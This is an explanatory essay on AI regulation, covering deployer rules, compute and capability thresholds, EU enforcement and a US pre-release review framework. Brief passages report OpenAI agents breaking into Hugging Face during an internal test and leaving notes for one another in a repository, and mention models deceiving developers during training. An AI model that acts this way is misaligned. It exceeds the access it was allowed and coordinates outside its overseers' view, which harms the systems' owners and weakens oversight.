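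SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but nobody can yet enforce it. In April, the AI company xAI sued over the 2024 law that SB 26-189 replaces, and the Justice Department asked to join the case, arguing that the 2024 law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. Under a court order that both sides requested, the attorney general will not pursue violations of either law that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request to block enforcement. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the state's rules to make that request, though Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) notes that it may decide not to. Applicants can still sue under older discrimination laws.

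### Why regulate the use?

The main argument for use-based rules is that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on how someone uses it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, according to *How should AI be regulated?*. Ng would regulate the blender and the bomb rather than the motor. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from lighter rules for developers, compares a model to a hammer. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't tell manufacturers how to make hammers.

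These analogies work well for AI used in hiring and credit, where the harm comes from a decision about a person, but badly for a model that can find flaws in a bank's computers by itself. A model might also help someone design a bomb, whereas a motor can only be one of the bomb's parts. Governments already regulate how companies make many dangerous things, including explosives and medicines, even though it is a crime to hurt people with them.

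A second strength of use-based rules is that they cover simple software. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, mostly averaged people's annual income over fortnights to check whether they had received too much in benefits. It wrongly claimed debts from hundreds of thousands of people. Laws about frontier models would not have covered the scheme because it did not need an AI model.

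Sector regulators had also spent years before ChatGPT applying existing rules to predictive systems in employment, credit, housing and public benefits, as *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes. American lenders have long had to give reasons when they refuse credit, however they make the decision, and Colorado's law extends a similar idea to job applicants. A banking regulator already knows how to recognize a bad lending decision, which a new AI agency would have to learn.

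Testing a model before release cannot replace this knowledge. An article in Fortune (2026) favours continuous evaluation in real use, on the grounds that regulators cannot predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when they certified it. This is a good reason to keep checking products after release, but earlier tests are still useful. A developer can find out whether a model can break into servers without knowing which customer will try it.

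Finally, use-based rules leave researchers free to build and share models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), argued that a model's creator, like the maker of a word processor, cannot prevent all harmful uses. In his view, if the law held creators liable for those uses, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to build general tools. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, adds that no country alone can limit what AI is capable of, because the knowledge is public and computing power is for sale. This argument applies less to the leading models than to ordinary ones, because only a few companies can afford to train the leading models.

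### What deployers cannot do

A deployer can check a product's results but usually cannot repair the model behind it. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer of Cornell Tech gives the example of a company that builds software to summarise doctors' notes. The company can test the summaries, add human review and monitor errors. But it cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the general model, and the model's developer cannot foresee every clinical use.

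If the company finds that the summaries sometimes leave out allergies, it can add a filter or switch to another model, but it cannot retrain a model that it reaches only over the internet. When the developer updates the model, the company's old tests may no longer be valid. Colorado partly addresses this by making developers tell deployers about a tool's limitations, the kinds of data used to train it, and any important updates. A hospital with this information can choose and monitor its software more carefully, but it still needs the developer to fix the model.

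Some harms happen before there is a deployer to regulate. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test at OpenAI. OpenAI might be called the deployer of its own agents, but taking a test isn't on any list of sensitive uses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published an argument that rules for uses and rules for models may both miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development, such as a model learning to deceive its developer during training.

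Duties on deployers also depend on the deployer's willingness to obey the law. A bank will post a notice about its hiring software to protect its reputation and licence, but a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will ignore a requirement to assess effects on fundamental rights. If the criminal wants help with a biological weapon, an arrest afterwards isn't enough, and only the company running the model has a chance to refuse the request.

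A list of uses will also always be incomplete. According to openparliament.ca, one witness told Canadian members of parliament that regulating a general model one use at a time was a losing game of "whac-a-mole" because nobody can count its applications. The witness applied this argument only to the more extreme risks, which is a sensible limit, because a legislature can write a good rule for hiring without listing every use of AI.

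### When a rule for deployers backfires

A rule for downstream companies can also change what the developer does. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) uses game theory to study this. In its game, a developer trains a general model and a specialist company adapts it for a field such as medicine.

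The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The developer then decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance, and each pays for its own work. If either drops out, both earn nothing.

In an earlier version of the paper, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) also solved a simpler game about safety alone. For example, suppose that a product earns $1 million multiplied by its safety score, and the two companies split this equally. A company that adds *x* points of safety pays $1 million × *x*², so each extra bit costs more than the last. With no rule, adding another hundredth of a point earns each company $5,000, which covers the cost of that hundredth until the company has added 0.25 points. Each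 company therefore adds 0.25 points, the product scores 0.50, and each company makes a profit of $187,500.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to score at least 0.40 for safety. The product scored 0.50 without the rule, but its score now falls to 0.40, because the developer can spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to add all 0.40 points. That costs the specialist $160,000 of its $200,000 share, and it accepts because a profit of $40,000 is better than none. The developer keeps its whole $200,000, which is $12,500 more than before.

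Without the rule, the developer would lose money by doing this. The specialist would add only its usual 0.25 points, and the developer's share would fall to $125,000.

| Minimum score | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final score | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| 0.40 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
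| 0.60 for the specialist's product | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | $297,000 | $0 |
| 0.30 for the developer's model | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | $185,000 | $212,500 |
| 0.30 for the model and 0.60 for the product | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | $210,000 | $210,000 |

In this example, a rule for the specialist alone backfires only if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by cutting back. A minimum of 0.60 makes the product safer, but the developer does just enough to keep the specialist from quitting and takes all the profit. With minimums for both companies, the product is just as safe and both earn more than they would without a rule. Each benefits from the other's extra work, and neither could have relied on the other's promise to do it.

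The published paper proves that every game of this type has some weak rule for the specialist that would backfire by reducing safety, provided that costs rise with the square of investment and both companies would put some effort into safety and performance without a rule. If the market didn't reward safety at all, there would be no safety effort for the rule to reduce. A rule that covers only the developer never backfires. A rule for the specialist can still backfire when the companies negotiate how to split the revenue after learning about it. In the simulations with such bargaining, however, only a narrow range of rules backfired, and they reduced safety modestly.

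Laufer and colleagues present this as a possible effect and don't measure it under any real law. Their game has only one developer, and they acknowledge that competition could weaken the effect because specialists would prefer developers that had invested in safety. Most of their analysis also includes only one specialist. A real developer sells the same model to thousands of businesses, and probably wouldn't make the whole model less safe because one state had set a standard for hiring software.

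The game also treats safety as a single number, so the specialist can always make up for what the developer leaves out. In practice, the company that summarises doctors' notes may be unable to fix a flaw in the model's weights, however much it spends. If the regulator's test detects the flaw, the company can't sell its product and the developer loses a customer, which gives the developer a reason to fix the model. If the test misses the flaw, the product can pass despite being less safe than its score suggests.

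The study is therefore weak evidence against Colorado's law, which sets no minimum level of safety and mostly gives people information and a right to human review. It is more relevant to the EU's high-risk rules, which set standards for finished products. The EU also places duties on the developers of general models, and regulating both did best in the game. But most of those duties concern documentation, and the stricter ones apply only to the most capable models. The provider of a smaller model could still leave much of the safety work to the hiring company's software supplier.

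## Can training compute pick out the models that matter?

Rules for deployers can't repair a flawed model, so legislators who worry about the model itself want to put duties on its developer. They need a criterion that separates a few powerful models from thousands of ordinary ones. The most common choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

When governments were choosing a measure in 2023, the alternatives to training compute looked worse. There were few agreed tests for dangerous abilities, and nobody can count a model's users before its release. Some AI companies also liked the idea of a compute threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, reports that Microsoft thought one might be "the best option on offer today".

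### How to count the operations

The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (weights) active for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. To predict the next token, the model uses each active weight in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change takes about twice as many operations. Two plus four makes six.

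The word "active" matters because many models divide their weights into groups and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3×10^24 operations. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give an answer about 18 times too high.

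Now take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4×10^11) × (4×10^13) = 9.6×10^25

That is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but just below the 10^26 in California's SB 53. If further training adds 10%, the total rises to 1.056×10^26 and the model exceeds California's threshold too. SB 53 counts such later training, according to a legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

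A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, training the model in the example would take about 25,000 of these chips 90 days. The owner of the data centre could therefore roughly check a developer's figure without seeing the model.

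The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, and any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. In the example, an estimate could fall anywhere from 6.7×10^25 to 1.25×10^26. The margin doesn't matter in the EU, because the whole range is far above the EU threshold. But a Californian official who allowed the same margin couldn't tell whether the model was covered.

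Deciding which computing to count is harder than adding it up. The guidelines count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer has another model write 100 practice examples and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. Safety testing doesn't count, nor do failed experiments that only taught the staff something.

### The thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. Companies had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, share the results of safety tests and describe how they protected the weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. A month after President Trump revoked the order, xAI released Grok-3, the first model to pass 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, a research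 group that tracks AI models.

The EU chose a lower threshold, 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk. When negotiators settled the Act in December 2023, Epoch AI's database held only four models above the threshold.

California first tried a threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, the earlier bill with the $10 million fine-tuning threshold. Under that bill, the computing also had to cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold.

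South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). It also uses a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations to classify a system as "high-performance AI". The system's operator may need a risk management plan and measures to protect users throughout the system's life, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A draft safety notice adds other risk-based criteria, as Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains.

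| Rule | Operations | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU guidelines | More than 10^23, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Model normally counts as general-purpose | Not binding |
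| EU guidelines | More than one-third of the original model's compute | Company that modifies a model becomes its provider | Not binding |
| US export control on weights, 2025 | 10^26 | Licence requirement | Never enforced; deleted November 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Safety framework and incident reports | In force |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | Risk management and user protection | In force |

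The Commission picked 10^23 because developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters, the size that the Act's preamble associates with generality. But the guidelines' own examples show that size and compute are only loosely linked. A model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold at 7.5×10^22, while one with only 600 million passes it because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

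The one-third rule settles when fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a model, which the Act left open. Somebody who modified the model in the example would have to use more than 3.2×10^25 operations to become its provider, which is over three times the threshold for systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts fine-tuning at about 1% of the compute of the main training run in most cases, and the Commission admits that few modifications currently qualify.

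If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines replace it with the legal threshold, so the limit for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25. In the example, a company that didn't know the original figure would become a provider after using about a tenth as much compute as a company that did.

A relative limit is fair to people who work with small models, because the same extra data takes more compute on a large one. But like SB 1047's $10 million figure, it misses changes that take little compute, such as removing a model's safety training. The guidelines may still cover these changes, because one-third is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

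### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the guidelines tell them to estimate the total before the main run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company has to keep counting in case later training takes the model over it.

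When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards aren't grounds for an exception, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model's risks still need managing even if its safeguards are good. The provider's best argument is that its model is much less capable than the most advanced ones.

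Each year, a provider can more easily argue that a given model above the compute threshold is not among the most advanced. The guidelines treat "most advanced" as a moving standard, while the threshold stays at 10^25 operations until the Commission changes it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1×10^25 operations. A new model with the same abilities would be unremarkable in late 2026, and its provider would have a good chance of rebutting the presumption. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so the threshold only determines whether the provider or the Commission must make the case.

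### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year, until 2 August 2026. During that year its AI Office collected notifications and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says such talks are still the office's "first tool of choice". If they fail, the Commission can demand information, test a model, order changes or take the model off the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

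Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the dialogues. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions, so the compute threshold already affects how closely the office looks at a company.

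OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies received requests for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

These requests concern how companies behave once the law covers them, not whether the 10^25 threshold covers the right companies. But the events behind the requests, including the Hugging Face break-in, took place during internal tests, which the Act may not cover because it exempts research before release. The commentary on Huxiu calls this a structural gap.

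The guidelines narrow the gap a little. They treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, and they count internal use as placing the model on the market if a product or service for other people depends on it. But it remains unclear whether the Act binds a developer that never means to sell its model, even if the developer knows before training that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The compute threshold is much less useful as an early warning if developers can wait until they sell a model to act on it.

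### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using compute. On average, models trained with more compute make fewer errors in prediction, which tends to bring wider abilities. A developer can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before training. Cloud providers can check it without learning trade secrets. A compute threshold is also difficult to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay under it will usually get a weaker model. Compute costs money, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms.

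They propose that passing the compute threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and require its developer to test it for risks. They don't claim that compute measures danger, and they would have the test results decide which safeguards the model needs. A regulator could require some precautions from the start, as long as it drops any that prove unnecessary.

Pistillo and colleagues reach a similar view, and want any threshold to come with a way of updating it. They also suggest that, without any new law, a court could treat very high training compute as evidence that a developer should have foreseen some harm.

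How accurate the filter must be depends on what happens to the models it catches. Catching a harmless model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a tolerable mistake if its provider only has to fill in forms and run some evaluations. The threshold would be too inaccurate to justify severe penalties such as prison. The EU and California mostly give compute the limited role that Heim and Koessler recommend, although in the EU the presumption also triggers a duty to reduce risks, not only to look for them.

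### How many models will pass the thresholds?

A fixed threshold covers more models as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many. It starts with the total computing power available for AI, which it assumes will grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of the 3.4-fold growth in a detailed forecast (75%) and the 6.3-fold growth seen in training from 2017 to 2023 (25%).

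They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023, when roughly 90% went to models at least a tenth the size of the year's largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median number of models by the end of each year, with the range that contained 90% of the runs.

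| End of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

A threshold set at one-tenth of the training compute of the largest model so far would instead catch about 14 to 16 new models a year throughout the period.

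Kumar and Manning checked their method by applying it to 2020–2023, and every actual count fell inside the predicted range. This is limited support, because they had built the method on data from the same years. Their median prediction for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and the actual count was 24. That is a slightly better test, though they had set the size of that year's largest model using real data.

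A later list from Epoch AI has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Its newest entries date from about the middle of 2025, so the count had already reached the bottom of the range forecast for the end of that year. The list is too old to test the forecasts for 2026. Epoch AI separately projected around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. This is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts rely on the same database.

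Many developers no longer publish how much compute they use for training, so outsiders struggle to estimate it accurately. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 operations, so nobody outside Anthropic can be sure whether it took more than 10^26.

These totals are not an exact count of the models the EU must supervise. Some models will never go on sale in Europe, and companies that heavily modify a model could add to the number. The database also leaves out obscure models, which makes the forecasts more likely to be too low. An office designed for four models in 2023 may have to supervise more than a hundred within five years, and most of them will be far behind the most advanced models.

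### Better algorithms

The most common complaint about compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train now could be matched with about 1.1×10^25 operations in two years and 3.7×10^24 in three. By then, a model could have an ability that once took enough compute to trigger California's law and still fall below even the EU's threshold.

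Epoch AI has data on how closely training compute and ability are related. When a developer didn't publish a model's training compute, the group estimated it from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method by hiding the known figures for several models and estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.

| Model | Actual operations | Estimate from its scores |
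|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 |

The first three are Chinese models with published weights, and all did better than their compute would suggest. Qwen-2.5 72B was below the EU's threshold but scored like a model above it. An average error of 2.2 is small compared with the gap between GPT-4 and Grok-3, which took roughly 20 times as much compute. So regulators could use compute to sort models of the same period into broad classes, but not to rank two models close to the threshold.

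The problem became more obvious in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had built it on V3, which was trained with 3.3×10^24 operations. Epoch AI believes that o1 was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, whose training compute it estimates at 3.8×10^25 operations. If that is right, two similar products were on opposite sides of the EU's threshold, and their compute differed more than tenfold. The same formula gives about 3×10^24 operations for Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025.

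The usual reply is that the leading developers use the same techniques in much larger training runs. The most capable models therefore still tend to be those trained with the most compute, even though matching last year's abilities takes less of it. Heim and Koessler add that efficiency improves gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust.

This reply works if the law is meant for the leading edge, the meaning of "frontier" that Toner and Fist preferred, but not if it is meant for every model above a fixed level of danger. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only a model that is good enough, and a cheap one with published weights may suit a criminal better because no company can switch it off. A legislature would have to raise the compute threshold over time to follow the leading edge, but lower it to catch a fixed level of danger.

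### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by training a small model, the student, on the output of a large one, the teacher. The EU guidelines count the compute the teacher uses to generate the student's training data, unless that data is publicly available, but they don't count the compute used to train the teacher.

Counting the compute used to generate training data can put the student very close to the EU's threshold. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, because the model makes a prediction without adjusting any weights. If the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example writes 10 trillion tokens, that takes 8×10^24 operations. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on them takes another 1.8×10^24. The total is 9.8×10^24, just under the threshold, although the student has learned from a model far above it. If the teacher had written 15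 trillion tokens and the developer had discarded the worst third, the total would be 1.4×10^25, and the student would be over the threshold.

Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student would also be a mistake, because every small model distilled from a large one would then be classed as large. A student is also usually weaker than its teacher, and the company that made the teacher already has duties if the teacher is on the market. Leaving out the teacher's compute does the most harm when a company keeps a powerful teacher for its own use and sells only the students. It also helps a rival that distils someone else's model. New York's legislature tried to address this in the bill it passed in June 2025, which also covered distilled versions of large models if they cost more than $5 million to make.

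### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Training compute leaves out the computation a model does when people use it. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8×10^11 operations per token, so a 500-token answer takes 4×10^14. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 200 times as much computation and may be much better, but the training total stays the same. Epoch AI didn't try to estimate the compute of reasoning models from their scores, because extra computation at the time of use changes the relationship between the two.

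Extra reasoning helps most when the model is already strong, so a threshold on training compute still covers many of the models that benefit. Extra reasoning is also expensive, which limits how many people can buy a lot of it, but a well-funded attacker needs only a few excellent answers and would pay for them. A regulator can account for this by allowing models a lot of reasoning during tests, though it has to know which models to test.

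Models learn to reason well largely through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore this stage and count only the compute used in the main training run, because the largest case they knew of added about 14% to that compute and measuring every later adjustment seemed impractical.

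That advice is outdated because developers now rely much more on training after the main run. The EU and California were right to count this later training. In the example, reinforcement learning takes about eight operations per parameter per token, two to generate an attempt and six to train on it. Doing this for three trillion tokens would add 9.6×10^24 operations, exactly the extra 10% that takes the model over 10^26.

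Counting these operations still doesn't measure how much they improve the model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. No choice of threshold can correct for this, because with a 20-fold gain, a model trained with 2×10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 4×10^25 while its official total hardly changes.

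### Specialised biological models

Some models work with DNA or proteins instead of language. They could help researchers design medicines, and might also help an expert make a pathogen more dangerous. Epoch AI looked for biological models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion units of DNA. That implies roughly 2.2×10^24 training operations, over 20 times the biological threshold in Biden's order but below every compute threshold now in force for high-risk general models.

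In the EU, such a model probably isn't a general-purpose model, because it doesn't generate language, images or video and does only a narrow set of tasks. Newsom's reason for vetoing SB 1047 was therefore good, although it applies equally to the law he signed.

Defenders of the general thresholds can answer that nobody designed them for biological models. These models need skilled users, and Heim and Koessler expect other regulation to deal with part of the risk from small models. A government could also bring back a separate, lower threshold for biology. That would at least identify the largest biological models, but it would not distinguish a model trained on crop genes from one trained on human viruses. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data to make the model less useful for weapons. Training data may be a better trigger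 for regulating biological models than training compute.

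## Can a law be triggered by what a system can do?

A model that can break into a hospital's computers is dangerous whether its developer used 10^24 or 10^26 operations to train it. A *capability threshold*, which depends on what a system can do, is more directly tied to potential harm than a compute threshold. It would cover a small, efficient model that can do serious damage and exclude a large one that can't. It would also remain useful as developers find ways to train models with less compute.

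A model's capabilities can determine whether a law covers it at all, as a compute figure does in California. They can also determine which extra safeguards a company must apply to a model that the law already covers.

### Thresholds that companies set

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks which capability thresholds they use to recognise a possible catastrophic risk, and how they test whether a model has reached them. The EU's code of practice similarly asks developers to define risk levels in terms of capabilities, and in both cases the developers choose the thresholds.

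A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework by meeting either of two conditions, as OpenAI explained before releasing its model Astra in September 2026. The first is that the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In the 2025 version, the second was that the model could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

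According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, which requires stronger safeguards both during development and before release. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a group of testers, then to more people doing defensive work.

This threshold is much more informative than a number of operations because it specifies the ability, the kind of victim and the amount of human help. But OpenAI decides what counts as "many" systems and how well defended they must be, and a company competing closely with others has a reason to make the threshold hard to reach. SB 53 also lets OpenAI change its thresholds if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework but has no clear way to penalise it for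 writing a lax one. A developer whose models all stay below 10^26 operations would not need a framework under California law, even if OpenAI would call one of those models Critical.

### High-impact capabilities in the EU

The EU's AI Act includes a capability test. Under it, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to have them. Officials should assess the capabilities directly with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

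The Act compares models with one another, so the Commission avoids the main difficulty with the American superintelligence bill, which is choosing a human standard. The comparison also keeps the category small as the technology improves. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites the Act's definition as one that can move with the technology, unlike California's fixed figure. But last year's best model can fall outside such a definition and still be just as useful to a hacker.

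The Commission can also *designate* a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Annex XIII of the Act, it must consider the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences. It must also consider benchmark results, with attention to how independently the model works and which tools it can use. The remaining criteria are the number of registered users and the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access.

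Only the benchmark results measure capability directly. Parameters, data and compute measure what went into the model, and user numbers measure its popularity. Popularity matters because the Commission may designate a model for having an equivalent *impact* even if its capabilities are weaker. A chatbot that is no use for hacking could arguably qualify this way if millions of Europeans ask it for medical advice.

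A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reconsider, but it must give new and detailed reasons and wait at least six months after the decision. Six months is a long wait because companies in this industry replace their best models several times a year.

A model can pose systemic risk under the Act only if it is general-purpose, and generality is also hard to measure. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has proposed testing models across a range of cognitive abilities instead of relying on one overall score. For example, one model might score 95% in language and programming but 5% in planning and visual reasoning, while another scores 50% in all four. Both average 50%. If the pass mark is 60%, the uneven model is competent in two areas and the even one in none. Lowering the pass mark to 40% makes the even model competent in all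 four areas and leaves the uneven model's result unchanged. Separate scores are better than an average, but somebody still has to choose the areas and the pass mark.

### A classified test in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 relies on a capability test and contains no compute figure. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which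 models qualify after consulting other officials.

The order also called for a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and could give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer could work with officials to choose these partners, who would get the model early, so the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. Nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing, according to its own text.

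A company can refuse to hand over a model, but the NSA can label the model without the company's consent. In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute pointed out that the NSA applies the label using a benchmark that companies can neither see nor contest. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The NSA could test a released model much as any customer would, but it would struggle to assess an unreleased one without the developer's help.

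The order's test is also narrow. It would not cover a model that could help design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also noted that major developers might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

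### The unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but it did not publish the text. Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous sources, who told Axios for its August *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though the framework does not clearly define either. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and officials from several offices would share the review. The White House asked for models close to release, not early versions.

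The framework's conditions are narrower than those in the order, which mentions neither closed weights nor state-of-the-art capabilities. A model without state-of-the-art capabilities that passed the NSA's cyber threshold would qualify under the order but perhaps not under the framework.

Excluding open models is the hardest part of the framework to defend on safety grounds. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer repair or withdraw the model, so a check before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said a voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. He is right about Chinese companies, but American companies also publish weights, and his argument doesn't cover them.

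Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, this would be one of the few rules anywhere on internal use, but it would apply only when a model is almost ready for release. A review that late could easily miss behaviour like that behind the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI researchers traced to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository.

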